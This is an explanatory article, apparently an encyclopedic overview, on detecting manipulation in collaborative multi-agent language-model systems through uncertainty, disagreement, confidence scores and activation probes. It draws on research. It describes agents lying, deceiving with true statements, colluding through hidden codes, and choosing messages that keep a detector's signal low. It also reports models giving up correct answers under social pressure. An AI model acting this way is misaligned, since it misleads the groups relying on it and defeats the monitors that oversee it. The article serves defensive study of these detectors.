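# Detecting manipulation in collaborative AI systems from uncertainty, disagreement and inconsistency

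## What the detector watches and what it is meant to catch

Manipulation detection in collaborative AI tries to notice when one member of a group of AI agents, or of people and agents, is steering the group towards a false result, while the group is still working. An agent here is a language model that works in several steps, with its own instructions and memory and often some tools. Agents in a group exchange messages, write to shared files, and settle on an answer by vote, by consensus or because one of them declares the discussion over. Any member who can write to the shared record can also distort it. One family of detectors computes a number from the collaboration itself, such as how undecided the agents are or how often they contradict one another, and raises an alarm when that number rises. These detectors do not check whether each message is true.

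Until recently, few agents worked together as peers, so the question mattered little in practice. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that exchanges between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. All the models had this evidence, but the weaker ones made little use of it.

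A month later, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of such systems. Of the 44 that mainly evaluate security, 42 fix the group's membership before the run begins. One of the settings these works test most has an attacker controlling a member, but they offer little evidence about groups that strangers can join.

### Five agents and one question

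Five agents, A to E, must decide whether a shipment is in the north or the south warehouse. Each has read a different part of the delivery log. They post their information in a shared message channel and then vote. The shipment is in the north warehouse. E has the correct answer, but its goal is for the group to answer "south".

The five agents are the *participants*, though in other systems some participants would be people. The channel is the *shared state*, which means anything that all participants read and write, such as a shared memory, a joint map or a record of beliefs. E's contribution is *manipulation* because it is deliberate and meant to move the shared state or the group's decision away from what honest work would produce. If C misread a line of the log and posted "south" in good faith, the channel would contain the same word, but this would not be manipulation. Suppose an operator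 asks every agent after each message how probable it finds "north", and uses the answers to calculate how undecided the group is. That number is a *signal*. A *detector* is a signal combined with a rule for when to raise an alarm, such as when the signal exceeds 0.8.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, ran an experiment very close to this one. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves, but each agent had seen only some of them. They ran each of 120 stories twice on each of three models, once with only honest agents and once where one agent who had seen the last move lied about it. A majority of the other four agents found the true location in 72.5% of the honest runs and in 14.17% of the runs with a liar.

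The most common signal is *entropy*, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. An agent that gives the north and south warehouses 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two options allow. An agent at 95% and 5% has about 0.29 bits. Entropy is the same whichever warehouse gets the 95%, because it doesn't depend on which option is right, and it goes down if E persuades everybody.

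High entropy can also come from either missing information or randomness in the outcome itself. B may be at 50/50 because it has not seen the last page of the log, and would move to 95/5 if it did. But if the question is where tomorrow's shipment will go, and the warehouses draw lots each evening to decide, B stays at 50/50 whatever it reads. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, make this distinction with examples from a system that interprets heart ultrasound. The system holds one diagnosis with a belief of only 0.72 because flow measurements are missing, and better data, models or reasoning would reduce that uncertainty. The physical noise in the ultrasound signal would remain even with complete information.

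A manipulator corrupts or withholds information, so its traces should appear in the reducible part of the uncertainty. Plain entropy doesn't separate this part from the irreducible part. Most reducible uncertainty also has causes other than manipulation. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, more than 75% of the votes were "unknown" before any agent had heard from another, when the honest and deceptive runs were still identical.

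### Failure, manipulation and the culprit

A detector could serve any of three purposes. *Failure detection* predicts that the group's result will be wrong, whatever the cause. *Manipulation detection* determines whether any participant is manipulating. *Attribution* identifies the participant responsible. People easily confuse the three, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025), for example, describes a monitor for agents that share a channel while they try to identify a culprit. The monitor estimates the chance of success from the entropy and related statistics of an agent's choices, and the game restarts when the estimate falls below a threshold. The setup resembles the running example, except that "rogue" here means confused, and no agent was trying to lose. The monitor also learned from games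 labelled only as won or lost. It is a useful failure detector, with gains of up to 17.4% in that game and up to 20% in a second environment. *The Value of Variance* (2026) supports the same use. It found that in debates between agents, wrong answers came with more changes of mind, more disagreement and higher entropy of the final output than right answers did.

Suppose such a monitor is watching the five agents. After E posts "south", C and D waver while B holds out for north, so the entropy rises and the monitor raises an alarm. The group then answers "south", so the monitor correctly predicted the failure. It has not shown that anyone manipulated the group, since an honest misreading by C could have produced the same entropy curve. If the operator then looks for the most uncertain agent, they will probably find B, which is honest and has two conflicting reports, rather than E, which is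 not uncertain at all.

The results of Yan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a failure detector would detect manipulation. A perfect failure detector would raise an alarm in every run in which the honest majority misses the truth, and in no other. That would be 309 of the 360 runs with a liar and 99 of the 360 honest ones. As a manipulation detector, it would have a *detection rate* (the share of manipulated cases that raise an alarm) of 86% and a *false-alarm rate* (the share of honest cases that raise one) of 27.5%. A third measure, *AUROC*, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. This detector would get 0.79, counting ties as half. A perfect failure detector is therefore a mediocre manipulation detector. Half of these runs had a liar; where liars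 are rare, most of its alarms would come from honest groups.

Conversely, manipulation can leave the answer intact. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pass a task along a chain. With the stronger of two models, the group failed 46% of the tasks in which a malicious agent inserted a corrupted intermediate result, counting only tasks that the group solved without an attacker. The group recovered in the rest. A failure detector should not flag those recovered tasks, so it would miss the manipulation in them.

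Laws and colleagues also had a language model audit a signed record of each run, and they report that it correctly attributes 98% of attacks. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, because the part of the audit that reads for meaning assumes that an attack has taken place and only names the culprit. Their comparison of prompts shows that an auditor told to look for mistakes can miss malice that is visible in the record. On the same records, the auditor named the malicious agent in 64% of cases on average when given a prompt adapted from work on failures, and in 96% when given a prompt that described what an attacker might want. For an attack that extracts another agent's memory, the rates were 14% and 100%. Picking one of the four agents at random would be right 25% of the time.

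The failure version of the task is not easy for current models either. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of runs that were known to have failed. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short transcripts and 82% of the long ones. It named the right step in 51% of the short transcripts and 36% of the long ones.

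The definition of the failure step can also place responsibility on an honest agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails, and holds the agent that acted at that step responsible. E's false post might not qualify if B could still have corrected it. The failure step might instead be D's announcement, made in good faith, that the group agreed on "south". In Yan and colleagues' experiments, honest agents carried on a lie after the liar was gone. The share of runs with a true majority was 46.67 percentage points lower when the liar was removed after its first false statement than when the same agent left without saying anything of substance.

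### From the lie to the alarm

The approach assumes that manipulation creates an inconsistency somewhere in the shared state, that the inconsistency raises the signal, and that the signal then crosses a threshold. Each of these steps can fail. Anthropic's scouts are the best case, because their reports overlap and a lie therefore contradicts another report.

An agent can deceive others using only true statements. Suppose E posts that the shipment was ready for loading at half past three and that a truck left for the south warehouse at four. Both statements are true, but the truck carried something else. The others infer that it carried the shipment, and no message contradicts any other. *Lying with Truths* (2026) formalised this kind of deception as locally true evidence that induces a globally false conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated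 via truthful evidence in open channel*, then tested it on 1,090 rumours from six news events. In one case, a count of 13 appeared beside reports of hostages in a café, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The models also often reported high confidence, so a detector that looks for uncertainty would have found little. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the runs ended in acceptance after the agent had reported a confidence of 0.8 or more.

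In other cases, the inconsistency exists but the signal misses it. In the runs with a liar that Yan and colleagues studied, a second witness of the last move always told the truth, so the record contained two incompatible accounts. Adoption of the liar's account still reached 70.7% of the other members' statements, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness's account. Uncertainty fell as the discussion went on, just as it did in the honest runs. The votes still contained some information, since runs with a liar ended without consensus more often, by 19.72 points. But a rule that looks for uncertainty rising from round to round would not detect the liar, and about half of the failed runs with a liar ended in agreement on the false place.

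The threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues tested a signal they call response dispersion. They showed a model each post on its own, recorded how far the post moved the model's belief in the rumour, and took the standard deviation of those movements. The signal separated attacks from ordinary news reports with an AUROC of 0.72. They then built artificial worlds in which they knew what the evidence supported, and set the threshold so that about 10% of feeds made of short, plain fragments would exceed it. Among full narratives whose conclusion the evidence *did* support, 81–100% exceeded it. The signal seems to have responded to storytelling more than to deceit, and a different threshold would not have fixed this, because the signal barely separated attacks from narratives made by the same procedure without adversarially chosen evidence (AUROC 0.42–0.55).

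Even if every link between manipulation and the alarm holds, the operator still has to infer manipulation from the alarm. That inference is safe only if little else raises the signal, but honest mistakes and hard questions raise it too. Justified dissent is the hardest case to handle. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents tasks in which the facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members held should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17–36%. A member who presses such a fact disagrees with the apparent consensus exactly as E does, so a detector that treats disagreement as proof of manipulation would silence the participant the group most needs to hear. Agreement doesn't reliably indicate innocence either, because, as Yang and colleagues point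 out, agents with a common model, prompt or source can agree without giving one another any independent support.

### Why use an internal signal at all

The alternatives also have gaps. A filter that recognises known attacks needs a list of them, and no such list would include E's two true sentences. Checking the group's answer against the correct one only works if the correct answer is already known, and then the group isn't needed. Digital signatures of the kind that Laws and colleagues use can prove who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true.

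A detector that uses a number computed from the collaboration itself doesn't need a list of attacks, or a correct answer at run time. Barbi and colleagues' monitor needed the outcomes of past games for training, but then used the turn count and the agents' output probabilities. In principle, a trick that nobody has seen before could still make B uncertain which of two reports to believe, and the detector could pick up that uncertainty. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) explicitly targets malicious agents and uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

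Not needing a list of expected attacks is a real but limited advantage of the internal signal. A language model that reads the record can also work without one. When Laws and colleagues told their auditor which attacks to expect, its average rose only from 96% to 97%. A manipulator who knows which number the operator computes can choose messages that keep it low. The internal signal's main remaining advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the simplest version uses probabilities that a model already produces with every word it writes.

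## Uncertainty inside a single model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. An operator who can see these probabilities can measure how uncertain the model was at that point without asking it anything. Barbi and colleagues built a monitor that works this way.

### From token probabilities to a reset

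In the game WhoDunitEnv, agents must pick one culprit from a line-up of suspects who differ in clothes, hobbies and mood. In the asymmetric variant, an agent called Accuser has the culprit's description but can't see the line-up, while its partner, Intel, can see all ten suspects but doesn't have the description. Accuser asks questions until it names a suspect or 31 turns have passed. In the symmetric variant, every agent sees all 20 suspects and has a few facts about the culprit, and any agent can end the game by making an accusation.

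The agents write out their reasoning before they act. Wherever an agent writes a suspect's number, in its reasoning or its action, the monitor takes the ten most probable tokens and computes up to three statistics. It uses only ten because commercial models may not provide the full distribution. All three statistics are based on surprisal, −log₂ p, which is larger for tokens with a lower probability p.

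- Entropy, H, is the average surprisal.
- Varentropy is the variance of the surprisal, V = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ − H)².
- Kurtosis measures how much of that variance comes from rare, extreme options, K = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ − H)⁴ / V².

Suppose Accuser has ruled out six of the ten suspects and finds the other four equally likely. Its entropy is 2 bits and its varentropy is zero, because the four options are equally surprising. If it instead gives one suspect 66% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, its entropy is again 2 bits, but its varentropy is about 3.8. Varentropy can therefore distinguish an agent that has narrowed the list from one that favours a single suspect without ruling out the others, even when their entropy is the same. The kurtosis in the 66% case is about 1.5. With 95% on the favourite it would be about 18, because nearly all the variance would then come from suspects the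 agent considers very unlikely.

The monitor keeps the highest value of each statistic in the turn, so a brief rise in uncertainty during the reasoning counts even if the agent ends up certain. A polynomial ridge classifier uses these maxima and the turn count to estimate the chance of success. It computes powers and products of these features up to a chosen degree, then fits a weighted sum of them to the results of past games, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. If the estimate is low, the game restarts with an empty channel, at most once or twice.

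Barbi and colleagues used 210 games to fit the classifiers, 90 to choose among them and 180 to test the best one. A classifier gained credit for firing at least once in a lost game and lost credit for firing at any turn of a won game. The chosen monitors had little in common. For Accuser, all three used the turn count, combined with varentropy for Qwen-2.5-72B, varentropy and kurtosis in a fifth-degree polynomial for Llama-3.1-70B, and entropy in a third-degree polynomial for GPT-4o. A fifth-degree polynomial can rise and fall several times, so a higher input value doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of success, and the monitors didn't learn a general rule that high entropy predicts failure.

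In the second environment, GovSim, agents fish from a shared stock that doubles after each round, up to its original size. The monitor reads the places where an agent mentions an amount of fish. Catches can't be undone, so a reset only repeats the latest discussion. Each game takes hours to run, so there were only 26 games for training, 14 for validation and 20 for testing.

### What the resets gained

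With one reset allowed, the share of WhoDunitEnv games that ended with the right culprit identified rose for every model. The gains are in percentage points over games without a monitor.

| Model | Asymmetric variant | Symmetric variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10.3 | 4.5 |

A second reset raised the average gain in the asymmetric variant from 9.0 to 11.8 points but added nothing in the symmetric one. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama with two resets and 14 suspects, where the monitor had been trained on games with 10 suspects.

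Some of this improvement has nothing to do with uncertainty, because a group that gets a second attempt will sometimes do better anyway. Barbi and colleagues therefore tested resets at random moments. For Qwen in the asymmetric variant, random resets raised success from 59.8% to 62.5%, while resets triggered by the monitor raised it to 70.1%. In the symmetric variant, according to their run-by-run results, Qwen won about 61.5% of games without resets, 64.2% with random ones and 66.1% with the monitor, so more than half of the gain in that variant came from trying again.

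Two ablations (tests that swap out one part of the method) used Qwen in the asymmetric variant. Using the candidate monitor with the worst validation score gave 62.0%, no better than random resets. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm and leaving the channel unchanged gave 56.6%, worse than doing nothing. This suggests that the damage was already in the shared state, and that a fresh agent reading the same false messages makes the same mistakes.

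In GovSim, groups of Qwen-1.5-110B kept the fish stock alive in 55% of games with the monitor and 35% without it. This 20-point gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to four more survivals in 20 test games and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. Groups of GPT-4o survived every game with or without the monitor, but fished more efficiently with it (76.0% against 69.1%).

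Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms from Llama games, but their results don't show how many resets were unnecessary. In 48% of the alarms an agent had posted false information, in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role and in 4% it had forgotten something its partner had said. They found no concrete fault in the remaining 24%, but this is a share of alarms, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate. A visible fault also doesn't prove that a reset was needed, since groups sometimes recovered from early mistakes and won. The monitor raised no alarm at all in some failed games, which made up 20% of all games. GPT-4o lost about 38% of its unmonitored games, so if the 20% applies to that model, the monitor missed roughly half of the losses.

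### Confused agents and certain liars

All the agents in these games were trying to win, so the monitor learned to recognise confusion rather than hostility. Barbi and colleagues replaced the crime story in the prompts with a search for a "winner" to give an award to, because the models struggled with words like "accuse" and "culprit". Someone could fit the same classifier to games labelled as manipulated or honest, but there is a reason to doubt that the agent's own probabilities would help much.

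When E, the liar in the warehouse example, writes "south", the probabilities at that point reflect what E is about to write, not where it believes the shipment is. E knows which word serves its goal, so its entropy there is probably close to zero. E's reasoning may show some hesitation if it compares possible lies, but an operator who can see that reasoning can read the plan directly.

It makes more sense to watch the agents that E is trying to persuade. Suppose C has seen good evidence and gives "north" a probability of 80%, which E's messages lower to 50% and then to 20%. C's entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit and then returns to 0.72, so a detector would miss the rise if it measured only C's final vote instead of checking after every message. Also recording whether the probability of "north" rose or fell would show that C changed sides.

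This method has two weaknesses. C would produce the same hump if it had been wrong and an honest colleague had corrected it. An agent that starts undecided produces no hump, because it moves from 50/50 straight towards "south" and its entropy only falls. Most agents in the experiment by Yan and colleagues began undecided, so their results seem mostly to fit this second case. Measuring the persuaded agents' uncertainty would work best where they have evidence of their own and their probabilities move under pressure.

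### Confidence under pressure

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, they challenged it with eight follow-up messages in random order. Some messages only asked "Are you sure?", some claimed that most people disagreed, and others suggested a particular wrong answer.

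Eight of the nine models held on to correct answers better than GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning. The models still differed widely from one another. GPT-OSS-120B gave up a correct answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, which is a concern here because E does the same.

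Confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct (AUROC 0.57) or whether a model would abandon a correct answer. When Li and colleagues split the correct answers into three equal groups by confidence, models abandoned 9.3% of the least confident, 6.7% of the middle group and 6.2% of the most confident. Each group had 193 answers, so the difference between the top and bottom groups is about six answers.

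The scores also stayed in a narrow band, with a mean of 93.5% and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the long reasoning, which they say raises the model's confidence in its answer. The narrow band probably also comes in part from their formula, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the phrase "The correct answer: X". Four of those five tokens are fixed wording. If a model gave the fixed wording a probability near 100% but X only 50%, the score would still be 87%. The lowest score they report, 75%, would correspond to about 24% for X, roughly the same as guessing among four options. The fixed wording can't explain much of the poor AUROC, however, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

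Another test supports the same conclusion. An earlier method had improved ordinary models by writing their confidence scores into the conversation. With GPT-5.1, average accuracy under pressure was 98.50% without scores, 98.29% with the answer's real confidence score and 98.88% with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. These differences are tiny, but they give no sign that the real scores contained useful information.

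None of this refutes Barbi and colleagues, who also measured probabilities during the reasoning and used the worst reading. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be, so a probability measured there mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning. A detector for current models would do better to measure probabilities earlier, and it would need to be retested on those models.

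How well confidence reveals failures can also depend on the agent's role. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between a Constructor and an Auditor, with another language model judging the reasoning and flagging critical failures. Despite the title, the target is again bad reasoning, as judged by a model. On a task that involved scoring work against a rubric, token-level confidence detected the Constructor's failures with an AUROC of 0.804 and the Auditor's with 0.634. If this gap holds elsewhere, confidence is a weaker signal for the agent whose job is to check the others. An operator who applies one threshold to every agent would therefore be relying on a number that means different things in different roles. Barbi and colleagues avoided this by training separate monitors for Accuser and Intel.

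### Probes on hidden activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations rather than its token probabilities, which are only the end of the computation. To build one, researchers record the activations h at a fixed layer while the model writes messages with known labels, such as honest or deceptive. They then find weights w for which the weighted sum w·h is high for deceptive messages and low for honest ones. The probe can detect a lie even when the model isn't uncertain, as long as lying leaves a pattern in the activations that carries over to new cases.

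Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applied this to collusion, where two or more agents secretly work together. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents were instructed to collude. They gave each agent a score and combined the scores into one number for the group, for instance by taking the highest score or the gap between the top two and the rest. They then tested the probes on tasks not in the training data.

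The results depended heavily on the kind of collusion. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner in code hidden in ordinary table talk. The best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 on each of four models. Language models that read only the transcript, without examples of such codes, couldn't distinguish these games from honest ones. But no way of combining the scores was best across all tasks, and an operator has to choose one in advance. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instruction.

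In the training data for these probes, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same secret instruction and refused it. A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. A classifier that knew only the length, number and position of an agent's messages and the size of the committee reached 0.88 at telling colluders from agents without an instruction, so a nearly perfect score on that comparison is much weaker evidence that a probe detects collusion than it appears.

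Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with the refusers among its honest examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 86% of attempts before the vote, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had relied mostly on the prompt. In repeats with other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

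Suppose an attacker plants "make the group answer south" in a document that both B and E read. E complies and B ignores it. A probe that reacts to the instruction flags both of them, even though B only read the document. The probe could still help reveal a planted instruction that the operator couldn't see, but its result shouldn't serve as evidence against B.

A probe can partly detect an agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the same prompt and let each choose whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of attempts, and its worst mistakes were on honest agents that coordinated in private. Training it on more examples didn't help.

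Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe that had mostly responded to prompts still ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), so it responds to more than the wording of an instruction. At its old threshold, however, it now raised false alarms in 21–28% of honest groups. They suggest the probe detects a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't rejected, but acknowledge it may have detected some other trace of the training.

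The reason to look inside the model is that colluders revealed so little in public. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe did better, but much of its advantage comes from the hidden instruction, which the public record doesn't contain.

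### When agents share their internal state

Some systems let agents exchange more than text. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache* (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to compute them again. One agent can pass this cache to another, which then continues as if it had processed the same text itself. The cache becomes part of the shared state, so E could send a harmless sentence together with a cache that pushes the receiver towards "south", and a detector that checks only the sentence would miss the manipulation.

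Checking whether the cache looks normal helps only against crude tampering, because an attacker can keep the cache's overall size in the usual range. A more reliable defence is a cryptographic code, computed with a secret key, that ties the cache to its sender, the session and the accompanying message. If anyone changes the cache in transit, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects the cache. This check needs no uncertainty estimate or threshold. But like a digital signature on a message, it doesn't stop E from sending a misleading cache under its own valid key.

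### What access each signal needs

| Signal | What the operator must see | What the operator must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy monitor of Barbi and colleagues | The ten most probable tokens wherever an agent names its choice | Past games labelled as won or lost |
| Confidence in the final answer | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | A threshold suited to the model and role |
| Activation probe | The activations of every agent it scores | Labelled messages, including some from agents that refused to collude |
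| Integrity code for a KV cache | The cache and its code on arrival | Secret keys for the legitimate senders |

Token probabilities are the easiest to get, and Barbi and colleagues could use them with GPT-4o, a commercial model. But their monitor needs successful games to train on, and they had none for two weaker models that almost never succeeded in GovSim. Probes require access to the running model, so, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, they can't be used on systems built on closed models behind a commercial interface.

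Human participants have no token probabilities or activations. An agent that belongs to somebody else has both, but the operator would have to trust the owner to report them truthfully, and the owner may be the manipulator. In a group that strangers can join, the operator can therefore rely on these numbers only for its own agents, which are more likely to be the targets of manipulation than the source.

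## Disagreement among participants

Every participant has to give an answer, and the operator can easily compare these answers even without seeing anything else. In the warehouse example, E's answer should at some point conflict with the other four agents' answers.

### Three ways to count conflict

*The Value of Variance* turns this idea into formulas for a debate among N agents. The agents first answer a question alone, then read one another's arguments and answer again for T rounds, and then take a majority vote. Let aᵢ(t) be agent i's answer after round t, where aᵢ(0) is its answer before any discussion, and let # mean "the number of".

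Within-agent uncertainty measures how often agents change their minds. It is a weighted average, λF + (1 − λ)M, of two rates:

- The flip rate, F = #{(i, t) : aᵢ(t) ≠ aᵢ(t + 1), 1 ≤ t < T} / (N(T − 1)), is how often agents change their answer from one round to the next.
- The belief revision rate, M = #{i : aᵢ(0) ≠ aᵢ(T)} / N, is the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first.

Between-agent uncertainty is the share of agent pairs whose answers differ, averaged over all rounds, including round 0. The share after round t is Cₜ = #{i < j : aᵢ(t) ≠ aⱼ(t)} / (N(N − 1)/2).

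System-level uncertainty, (H̃ + D + L)/3, describes the final vote:

- H̃ is the entropy of the group's final answers, divided by the highest value possible for that number of candidate answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. Unlike token entropy, it needs only the answers themselves.
- D is 1 if any agent disagrees with the rest and 0 if the vote is unanimous.
- L is the share of agents whose removal would change the majority's answer.

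### A takeover, round by round

Suppose agents A, B, C and D start with the correct answer, "north", and agent E says "south". E persuades C in the first round, then D, then A, then B. The five agents form ten pairs.

| After round | Say "north" | Say "south" | Share of pairs in conflict | System-level uncertainty if the debate stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
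| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column counts a tie as a changed decision.) Both signals are zero when the manipulation is complete. If E had persuaded nobody, the vote would have stayed at four to one and the group would have answered correctly, but system-level uncertainty would have ended at 0.57. A detector that uses only the final vote could therefore flag a failed manipulation and miss a successful one.

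Averaging over the rounds preserves some evidence of the conflict, but it doesn't distinguish the takeover from a case where E stays isolated throughout. Between-agent uncertainty is 0.4 in both cases, since the five shares for the takeover add up to 2.0. To tell them apart, the operator would need to keep the whole sequence. The entropy term could help, depending on how one reads the paper. The main text says it covers the answers from all rounds, while the formal definition uses only the last round. With all 25 answers included, 10 for "north" and 15 for "south", the takeover would leave a system-level uncertainty of 0.32 instead of zero.

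The within-agent measure detects the takeover but flags the wrong agents. Four of the five agents end with a different answer from their first, so M is 0.8. F is only 0.2 because its definition starts at round 1, which excludes C's change of mind in the first round. The victims make all of these changes, and E never changes its answer.

Suppose instead that the shipment is in the south warehouse, everyone is honest, and only E has read the last page of the log. E convinces one colleague per round, and the group ends up with the right answer. Every number in the table stays the same, including the initial 0.4, which now comes from a lone dissenter who is right. None of the formulas uses the correct answer or anyone's intentions, so no threshold on their values can distinguish this debate from the takeover.

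Looking for a participant who never moves while others move towards it would catch E, but it would also catch honest participants. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was simply stubborn. It revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet other agents cited its reasoning 324 times when they changed theirs, even though it was among the least accurate of the three agents. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied debates in which one agent had received false information but did not intend to deceive. Other agents switched to its answer 0.17–0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03–0.15 times for the answer of an ordinary peer. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often, not because it was unusually persuasive.

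### Wrong answers and attacked debates

*The Value of Variance* tested its measures on groups of five different open models that debated for five rounds. The questions came from the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). On GSM8K, system-level uncertainty averaged 0.67 when the group was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. The pattern held for all three measures on all three benchmarks.

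A further test used an automated method to turn one agent into a saboteur, whose reasoning looked sound but led to wrong conclusions. The measures still separated wrong answers from right ones. On GSM8K, the average scores of wrong and right answers differed by 2.24 to 3.53 times the typical spread of the scores (Cohen's *d*), and the difference was largest for system-level uncertainty. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94 to 0.99. The correlation between system-level uncertainty and accuracy was slightly stronger with the saboteur (−0.89) than without (−0.82).

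These are good results for failure detection. But all the answers in this test, right and wrong, came from debates with a saboteur, so the comparison can't show whether the measures would have revealed the saboteur's presence. Another of the paper's tests has the same limitation. It ranked attacked debates by uncertainty and kept only the least uncertain half, which raised accuracy to as much as 100%. *The Value of Variance* concludes from this that the measures distinguish normal from adversarial reasoning, but the test recorded only how many of the remaining answers were correct, not how many honest debates it had discarded. None of the tests tried to identify the saboteur.

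The paper's averages hint that manipulation raises uncertainty by more than the resulting errors explain. On GSM8K, one saboteur raised the average system-level uncertainty from 0.285 to 0.522 and lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 54.9%. If wrong and right answers had kept their average uncertainties of 0.67 and 0.09 from before the sabotage, the additional errors would have raised the overall average to only about 0.35.

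How useful this is for a detector depends on how much the scores of attacked and honest debates overlap, which the averages don't show. Differences between tasks and groups are also as large as the effect of an attack. Honest groups of three averaged 0.372 on GSM8K, more than groups of five with a saboteur on TruthfulQA (0.362) or CommonsenseQA (0.338). An operator would need at least a separate threshold for each task and group size.

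### Training agents to agree

*The Value of Variance* also uses its measures to train the agents. After each practice debate, an agent receives the reward

α(1 − flip rate) + β(1 − between-agent uncertainty) + γ(1 − system-level uncertainty) + δ × (1 if the majority is right, otherwise 0).

The first three terms reward stable answers and agreement, whether or not the group is right. A warm-up phase measures each agent's uncertainty, which sets its weights. More uncertain agents get larger α, β and γ and a smaller δ.

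If all four weights are 1, a group that gives the same wrong answer from start to finish earns 3, while a group of five that is right but has one persistent dissenter earns 3.03. The reward for being correct barely exceeds the reward lost to the dissent. When agents have an average uncertainty of 0.4 on every measure, the paper's rule multiplies the first three weights by 1.6 and divides the last by 1.6. The unanimous wrong group then earns 4.8 and the correct group with a dissenter earns 3.87. The training aims for groups that are both right and unanimous, and these still earn the most.

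It seems to have worked. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.4% to 92.3% for honest groups and from 54.9% to 79.6% for groups with one saboteur. System-level uncertainty fell sharply at the same time:

| Benchmark | Untrained, honest | Untrained, one saboteur | Trained, honest | Trained, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.058 | 0.125 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.235 | 0.362 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
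| CommonsenseQA | 0.225 | 0.338 | 0.052 | 0.108 |

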